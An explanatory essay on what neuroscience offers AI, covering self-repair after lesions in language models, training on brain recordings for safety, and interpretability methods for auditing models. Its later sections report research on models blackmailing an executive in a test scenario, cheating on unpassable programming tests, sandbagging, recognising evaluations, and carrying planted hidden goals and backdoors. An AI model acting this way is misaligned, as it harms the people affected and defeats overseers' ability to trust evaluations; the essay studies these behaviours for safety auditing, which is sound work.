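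Similar symptoms are thus weak evidence of similar organisation. The evidence would be stronger if the same symptoms occurred together in models and patients, persisted across tasks and dissociated under corresponding lesions. The aphasia studies tested the first two conditions, and the models mostly failed to meet them.

### When later layers compensate

Lesions that cause no symptoms are also hard to interpret. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and only minimal ones when they damaged two components together. The damaged parts may have been unimportant, or other parts may have made up for the loss.

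*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units during training and so encourages networks not to rely on any one of them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads and a much wider range of text. This compensation, called self-repair, occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect, noisy and stronger for some heads than for others.

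One cause is that some later units partly cancel the output of earlier parts. Suppose the model's score for the right next word is 5. One head contributes 4, the rest of the model contributes 3, and a later layer subtracts 2, half of the head's contribution. Without the head, the later layer has nothing to subtract, so the score is 3. Removing the head lowers the score by only 2, so a researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's direct contribution by half. No other part has taken over the head's role, so "repair" is a slightly misleading name. To measure the direct contribution, a researcher can hold the later layers at their original activations while removing the head.

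Lesions can also help find the parts of a network responsible for a recovery. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted text, disabled four, six or all eight attention heads in a layer at a time. It made the heads give equal weight to every word so far, so they could no longer select relevant words.

Brains also compensate for damage. Han, Andreas and colleagues point out that some people who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life develop nearly normal cognitive abilities with the other. According to Fridriksson and colleagues, strokes in adults reveal which functions the remaining tissue cannot adequately take over. But a child's brain reorganises over years of further learning, while self-repair in a language model happens within a single pass through the layers, with no change to the weights. The patients in the stroke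 study had chronic aphasia, so their symptoms were those that remained after any recovery, whereas the researchers tested the language model without letting it relearn. Training a damaged model before testing it would make the comparison with these patients fairer.

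## What brain recordings offer AI alignment

Brain recordings may also help to make AI systems safer. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, survey the possibilities more widely than anyone else. They start from the observation that people cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and usually cooperate, and that these abilities depend on how the brain works. Three of the proposals they discuss rest on quite different premises:

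- Training on brain data could make a system more robust, so that small changes to its input do not cause large errors. This assumes that recordings contain whatever makes brains robust, that training can transfer it, and that the result improves on existing defences.
- Training on human data could make a system represent the world as people do, so that it generalises as they expect. This assumes that people broadly share a way of representing the world, that a system with the same representations would extend them to new cases as people would, and that misunderstanding is a large part of the danger.
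- Knowledge of how brains produce social motives could help engineers design the motives of AI systems. This assumes that fairly simple mechanisms underlie human kindness and cooperation, that neuroscientists can identify them, and that they would have similar effects in a machine.

### Robustness from the visual cortex

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a network confidently labels "microwave" after a change too small to see. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate such examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation. The most robust networks for CIFAR-10 and a similar image set with 100 classes took about as much to train as GPT-3.5, and they still did worse than people.

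Other researchers have tried to copy robustness from animals. They train a network to classify images as usual, but add a penalty for representing the images differently from the animal's brain:

loss = classification error + β × difference from the brain

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In 2019 Li and colleagues did this with the responses of about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 to 5,100 photographs. When they added random noise to small greyscale test images, the penalty raised accuracy by 22.5% with ten classes and 12.9% with a hundred. Dapello and colleagues (2022) used 188 neurons in macaque IT and tested the network, CORnet-S, with deliberate attacks. Accuracy rose by 20.9% on images like those the monkeys had seen and by 11.1% on more varied photographs. These attacks were mild, changing each pixel by at most 0.1% or 0.2% of its range. Adversarial training commonly has to withstand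 changes of about 3%.

Both gains are relative to networks with no defence at all. Mineault and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind make the same comparison, although adversarial training is the more relevant rival. They therefore compared the two methods in a simulation, with an adversarially trained network in place of the brain. They trained student networks to classify simplified digits, in some cases also requiring the similarities between the student's activations to match those of the robust network. With the least training data, accuracy under attack was as follows:

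| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matching activations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point. The paper estimates that doubling the computation could give the same improvement.

The simulation's conditions were also more favorable than real brain recordings would offer, because the student had the same architecture as its teacher and could copy activations without noise. When Mineault and colleagues repeated it with photographs and added noise to the teacher's activations, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. The noise they added was at most 10% of the size of the activations, which is less than single responses from cortical neurons usually contain.

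Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robustness is "rather narrow". They suggest recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, since existing datasets contain only responses to unaltered ones, and they hope that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire better algorithms. The experiments with real recordings all used fairly small vision networks. Language models are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, but it is not obvious how data from a monkey's visual cortex would help defend them against misleading text.

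### Teaching networks what people find similar

An image network may label a cow on sand as a camel because the background usually predicted the animal in its training photographs. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wrote part of the survey, calls mistakes that no person or animal would make "alien errors". People can prepare for mistakes they can anticipate, but he argues that nobody would accept a self-driving car that occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child, even if it had fewer accidents overall than human drivers.

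Some of these errors come from the labels. ImageNet's thousand categories include 90 breeds of dog, but the labels don't record that two breeds are more alike than a dog and a lorry. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to supply this missing information using human judgements of similarity rather than brain recordings. According to Mineault and colleagues, Muttenthaler's team first fitted a teacher model to people's judgements about sets of three images. They then used the teacher to generate similar judgements for a much larger set of ImageNet images, and fine-tuned large vision models to reproduce them. The tuned models matched human similarity judgements more closely, learned new categories from fewer examples, and were more accurate on images unlike those in their training data.

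This is good evidence that human judgements can improve a vision model's representations. It is weaker evidence that the model will generalise as people expect, because a benchmark for unfamiliar images measures accuracy, and a more accurate model can still make errors that people would not make. It also does not show how a system would interpret an ambiguous instruction.

Other behavioural data can also improve robustness. In the ClickMe dataset, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. When researchers trained vision networks to give weight to the same parts, the networks relied less on fine detail, resisted adversarial attacks better and resembled neurons in IT more closely, without any training on neural recordings.

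### Brain-tuning speech and language models

Brain-tuning trains a network directly on brain recordings, changing the network as well as the map from its activations to brain responses. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For each stretch of audio, they averaged a speech model's outputs over time and added a linear layer to predict the response in tens of thousands of voxels. They then trained the new layer and most of the speech model by backpropagation to reduce the squared prediction error. They trained a separate model on each person's recordings.

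They tried this on three models with about 90 million parameters each. In the language areas, tuning raised the brain score on a new story by about 30% for two of them, but not significantly for the third, the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper. Simple features of the sound had explained most of the original models' success in these areas, but they accounted for less of the score in all three tuned models. The tuned models also did better at recognising speech and at several related tasks. Tuning on recordings that did not match the audio gave no such benefit, so extra training alone cannot explain the improvement.

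Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improves the models' understanding of meaning, but their results only partly support this. Two of the tasks they consider most dependent on meaning are identifying speech sounds and identifying a sentence's phonetic type, and neither obviously requires understanding the sentence. They chose these two because training on a text model's activations also helped with them. One model got slightly better at recognising emotions, a task closer to social behaviour, and the other two got slightly worse.

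Moussa and Toneva later tuned a single model on recordings from three people, about 16 hours each. For people not in the training data, the tuned model matched the original model's best brain score with about a fifth as much data. With all the data, its score was up to 50% higher. Scores also improved for 16 people in another experiment who had heard a different story. On two speech tasks, the model improved with more recordings until it matched a speech model tuned on activations from Llama 2, a text model. Tuning on Llama 2 activations requires no brain scans, so performance on these tasks is no reason to prefer recordings.

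Toneva's main aim is to develop better model organisms for neuroscience. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), she reports that tuned models follow the brain's order of processing more closely. She acknowledges that tuning a large model takes more brain data than any one study usually provides. In vision, Gokce and colleagues found that the gains in brain score were slight and that accuracy fell slightly.

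Researchers have also tuned text models. In 2019 Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe trained BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) lists more recent projects on social cognition, which use recordings of people watching *Friends*, and on robust reasoning in language models.

The experiment closest to alignment had a null result. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI recordings of people who had read about harmful, impure and neutral acts and rated how wrong each one was. The researchers tuned four models, the largest with 864 million parameters, on these recordings, on a benchmark of moral judgements called ETHICS, or on both. Tuning did not significantly raise the brain score. For the largest model, training on both changed the score from 0.271 to 0.273.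 Adding the recordings to ETHICS training did not reliably improve accuracy on the benchmark.

Karpov and colleagues think they need more data, and Mineault and colleagues agree that a lack of data may explain the failure. The models did not become more similar to the brain, so the experiment cannot show whether greater similarity would have improved their moral judgements. Success on ETHICS would also have been limited evidence of safety, because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, and a model with that ability may still do those things.

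### When recordings are worth their cost

Engineers already train language models on enormous amounts of human behaviour, including text and people's ratings of answers. Brain data have to add something to this at a reasonable cost. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information each source provides per second. Speech conveys about 39 bits, and many other kinds of behaviour convey no more than 10, by one estimate. The best decoders they list extract about 7 bits per second from fMRI when reconstructing text, and about 13 from electrodes in the brain when reconstructing speech. These rates are only roughly comparable because they come from very different experiments. fMRI also needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet, whereas thousands of people can rate answers online.

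The stronger case for recordings is that they may contain information that behaviour does not. A person's choice does not reveal all the steps that led to it, and people often cannot explain their own intuitions. Mineault and colleagues hope recordings could help train models on moral judgement, trust and intent, including cases where a person's thoughts and behaviour differ.

Most of the recordings in these experiments can't test that hope, because the subjects were only watching pictures or listening to stories. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording people for ten hours or more each while they play games that involve cooperation, ethics and reasoning about others, such as *Diplomacy* and poker. Recordings of people playing simpler video games existed in 2024, but Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to tune a model on them.

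### Copying the sources of human motives

Better representations do not determine what a system tries to achieve. A proposal called brain-like AGI safety, which Mineault and colleagues summarise, therefore focuses on where human motives come from. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and takes up an estimated 96% of the brain, learns its contents during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, neuroscientists should work out the innate drives behind social and moral intuitions, without having to decipher everything an adult has learned, and engineers should edit these drives and build them into AI systems.

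This would suit reinforcement learning, in which engineers specify a reward and the system learns how to obtain it. The brain does something similar. Certain neurons that release dopamine signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward, V is the value the animal expected before the event, V′ is the value it expects afterwards and γ discounts the future. Neuroscientists might be able to record δ and work backwards to r. If δ is 0.3, V is 0.5 and γV′ is 0.6, the reward is 0.2. But if V was really 0.7, the same signal implies a reward of 0.4. The recording therefore reveals the reward only if the researcher also knows what the animal expected. Real dopamine neurons complicate this further, because their signals differ from one another and change with the animal's internal state.

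Inferring rewards from behaviour has a similar problem, since many rewards can explain the same actions. Brain scores don't identify what the brain optimises either. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts as well as one trained to predict the next word.

The best-understood learned reward comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when it sings better than expected. This shows how a brain can turn something learned from others into a reward. Researchers know much less about affection, parental care and other social rewards, which the proposal most depends on.

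Mineault and colleagues think human-like rewards could still prevent some disasters. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Many human drives weaken once satisfied. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a person has drunk enough. An AI whose reward for paperclips faded in the same way would have less reason to continue. But the researchers also note that the reward from food never fades completely, perhaps because the body can store fat, and that money may work like food. A faithful copy of human rewards would therefore include some with no natural limit. The researchers report no experiments on AI systems for this proposal, so its premises remain untested on language and vision models.

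### Would a brain-like system be safe?

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that human brains also produce war, cruelty and deception, and that people favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They argue that engineers should therefore copy robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, but not these faults. They don't want exact copies of human motives either, and suggest that AI systems should have different, complementary roles, since competing for the same role could lead to conflict.

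Selective copying is reasonable for perception but harder for social abilities. Theory of mind, which Mineault and colleagues want to reproduce, lets people infer what others believe and want. This knowledge helps people cooperate, but liars need it too. Separating the desirable uses from the undesirable ones would require understanding the motives that direct the ability. People's good behaviour also depends on their upbringing and on living among others of roughly equal power who can punish them. An AI system with the same innate drives would not have a human childhood and might not have any equals.

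A system that lacks human concepts may misinterpret an instruction in a situation its designers did not foresee, whatever its goals. Brain data would be useful if they helped systems share human representations and so reduced such misunderstandings. Similar perception does not guarantee similar goals, however, and brain data could not stop a system that understood its instructions from ignoring them.

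As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration that brain data improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. A fair test would tune one copy of a language model on brain recordings, another on behavioural data that cost the same to collect, and a third on neither. Researchers could then compare how often each copy misinterpreted instructions, deceived users or took unauthorised actions.

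## What neuroscience methods offer the inspection of AI systems

Counting how often a model deceives users is informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and newer models often recognise tests. In one test, a language model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail him, so the researchers had to study the behaviour in an earlier version.

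One model could pass this test because it would not blackmail anyone, and another because it recognises that it is being tested. Both would give the same answers, just as the networks that Huang and colleagues altered internally kept their behaviour. Safety researchers therefore look for evidence inside the model, mostly with methods familiar to neuroscientists.

### Recording, localizing, stimulating and lesioning

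Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a model's activations to neural activity in the human brain, since both carry information that is hard to decode. Researchers record activations and interpret them with probes or sparse autoencoders. They have also begun to train language models to describe activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, and has recovered secret words that the other model was trained to conceal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release,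 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

Researchers can localize a function in an artificial network as they do in a brain scanner, by comparing activity between two conditions. In a network, the comparison usually identifies a direction in activation space instead of a set of voxels. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the difference between a model's activations for honest and dishonest responses as a direction for honesty.

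Physiologists stimulate a brain area with an electrode to see what the animal does. The equivalent in a language model is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model works:

x ← x + s·n·v

where x is the list of activations in a layer, v is the direction (with a length of 1), n is the average length of x over many texts, and s is the strength. If n is 100 and s is 0.05, steering adds 5 units of the direction. A negative s suppresses the direction, which is roughly a lesion. Researchers can also lesion individual features from an SAE or a similar method.

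### Desperation and blackmail

In one study, Sofroniew and colleagues first recorded a model's activity and then stimulated it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They computed a direction for each emotion by taking the average activation over its stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions. To reduce confounds, they removed the components along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. They also checked that the directions tracked meaning and not only emotional words. For instance, activity along the directions changed when the dose of painkiller in a user's message rose from safe to dangerous and the rest of the message stayed the same.

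They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, the way chess players are rated from their wins and losses. Activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" direction when the model read about them tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), while those that more strongly activated the "hostile" direction tended to have lower ratings (r = −0.74).

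These correlations could arise even if the model did not use the directions when choosing. The researchers therefore steered the model while it read one half of the activities but not the other. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, 212 points would turn an even choice into a preference of about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the correlations in the first experiment predicted the effects of steering well (r = 0.85).

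The blackmail test gave a similar result. The "desperate" direction was more active on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, and steering changed how often the model resorted to it:

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In the reported example, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so reading it would not have revealed the cause.

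The increases in blackmail are good evidence that the desperation direction influences behaviour. The decreases are harder to interpret, because steering towards "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail. A lower rate therefore does not show that the model normally blackmails people because of desperation.

### Models with a planted goal

Nobody has independently confirmed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised those evaluations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that inspection tools are most needed where no other method can check their answers, and that Anthropic hedges such findings accordingly in its published reports on its models. The remedy is to try the tools on a system whose workings are known, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor. Safety researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular bad trait.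 Szablewski and colleagues credit this idea to Hubinger and colleagues (2023). A year later, Hubinger's group trained language models with backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, that persisted through safety training.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and sometimes have biases that it can exploit. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first gave the model documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to satisfy some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy listed biases that it had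 not been trained to satisfy, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

They used this model in an auditing game, in which four teams who did not know the model's goal tried to find it. Three succeeded. Teams could inspect the features of an SAE, and Szablewski and colleagues report that this led to the goal. In another technique, the model wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. This can expose information that a model has learned to hide only when it answers as the assistant.

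Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, knowing what the goal was. They trained an extra network to reproduce its computations using millions of features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influence one another. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. But when the researchers formatted 100 short questions and requests as conversations with an assistant, it was active in all of them. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem.

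To test whether this feature and several related ones affected the model's answers, the researchers suppressed them:

| Behaviour | Normal | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Telling the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

(The last two rows come from the same question, about law schools.)

The same features contributed to three quite different behaviours, which is better evidence of a general goal than a large effect on one behaviour. However, the researchers normally suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its activation, which goes further than silencing it and may disturb the model in other ways. They also knew which features to look for, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how the goal works than of the method's ability to find it.

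### Later auditing games

People can play an auditing game on a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including agreeing with users who are wrong and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each trait with two ways of training the model not to admit to it gave 56 models. The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

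With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many automatically generated pieces of raw text, raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the average by nearly four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

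The investigator was responsible for some of these failures. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE gave a useful clue by showing features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as what the tool can do, though this may become less true as investigators become more capable.

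Human auditors have also done badly when somebody was trying to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless. After 160 hours of work, the team had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With permission to train the models and another 80 hours, it classified two of the five correctly. Marks and colleagues' game included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often auditors wrongly flag one.

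### Are planted traits easier to find?

A planted trait may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a trait by training a finished model intensively on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that appear even when the model is doing something unrelated. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

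Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers used the more realistic method of working the quirk into the model's ordinary later training. It was 16.3% for models of a different design that had learned the quirk only from the first models' answers. The strongest results also usually required comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, which the developers of a real model may not have.

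Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in existing models instead of planting it. Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the function's output as numbers from 2 to 9 when it was numbers from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the misreading.

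Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It saw the original exchange and could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In their cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the tools seldom showed how it was connected to the behaviour. The autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

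This is a serious warning, but it does not settle the objection, because the test changed two things at once. The behaviours were natural, and the question was about the effect of an edit instead of the identity of a hidden trait. A natural hidden goal might still be easy to notice if it were active in every conversation, as the planted goal was in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment.

Planting a trait in a model can also make the trait harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting often damages a model's other abilities. For example, models trained to give one-word decisions about buying a car could no longer explain them. Wang and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a model into the words they favour as output, on 19 of the models released by Szablewski and colleagues. It worked better on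 models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to hold a conversation (0.61). A good tool can therefore perform poorly on a model organism because the training damaged the model.

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where W₀ is an original weight, W₁ is the same weight after training, and q is between 0 and 1. A weight that training had moved from 0.5 to 0.7 would become 0.6 if q were 0.5. A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the trait, so researchers have to check that the trait is still there.

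### Suppressing a behaviour without removing the goal

A probe that responds when a model is deceptive may be detecting something other than deception. In the sandbagging game, deception probes correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tasks. But the opposing team had trained some models to have harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these habits also triggered the probes. Comparison with an untrained network would not expose this error, because the model learned the habit during training. Auditors need to test a probe on honest models with unusual habits, then check whether changing the activity it reads changes the model's deceptive behavior.

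An intervention may stop a behaviour but leave its source in place. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model with the planted goal to name the best ingredient for soup, and it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", although those features had contributed only weakly to the original answer. The original answer came mostly through more direct pathways, which the researchers think training had built because chocolate was one of the biases it rewarded.

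Suppose a model answers "chocolate" to a question about soup. The goal adds 2 to the score for "chocolate" and the direct pathways add 3, for a total of 5, while the next-best answer scores 4. Suppressing the goal lowers the score to 3, so the answer changes, but the model would still suggest chocolate for a cake if the next-best answer there scored only 2. Suppressing the direct pathways lowers the score to 2, which also changes the answer about soup but leaves the goal intact, so the model would go on adding verses to its poems. An auditor who tested only the soup question could not tell these two lesions apart.

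An intervention that stops one harmful behavior sometimes produces another. With the strongest steering away from "calm", Sofroniew and colleagues' model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair instead of blackmailing him. A measure that counted only blackmail would have recorded an improvement. Auditors can also underestimate the importance of a lesioned part when other parts of the network compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair.

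Training can remove a behaviour just as narrowly. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the models' full performance on that kind of test, but demonstrations from tests on which the models had not been underperforming did not. Taylor and colleagues still recommend training on demonstrations from the test of interest, since it lets developers measure what a model can do even if they can't tell whether it was sandbagging. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

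### What full access makes easier

These problems are easier to handle in artificial networks than in brains. A neuroscientist who can't explain a recording may suspect an unrecorded brain area or a change in the animal's state. Lindsay points out that researchers studying an artificial network don't have this excuse, because they can observe and alter all of it.

Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an artificial network from exactly the same starting point, whereas a monkey remembers earlier sessions and a surgical lesion is permanent. Sofroniew and colleagues ran each version of the blackmail scenario 50 times, and could add or remove the steering at will. Karvonen and colleagues changed prompts and collected new answers, and a complete investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars. An auditor can therefore afford to test a suspected goal in many situations, including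 ones where it should have no effect.

Access to a model's internal representations may be useful for studying test awareness. If a model behaves well in a test, researchers can suppress its representation of being tested and run the test again. If it then behaves badly, and similar steering in unrelated directions does not have the same effect, its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. In 2025 Hua and colleagues tried a version of this on a model organism of test awareness, steering it to act as it would in real use.

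Outside auditors can do little of this without the developer's permission, because steering and recording require access to the model's internals. Developers have that access but still lack adequate methods of analysis. In Lindsay's words, "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". Lindsey and colleagues could read every weight and activation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their own company's model, but their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
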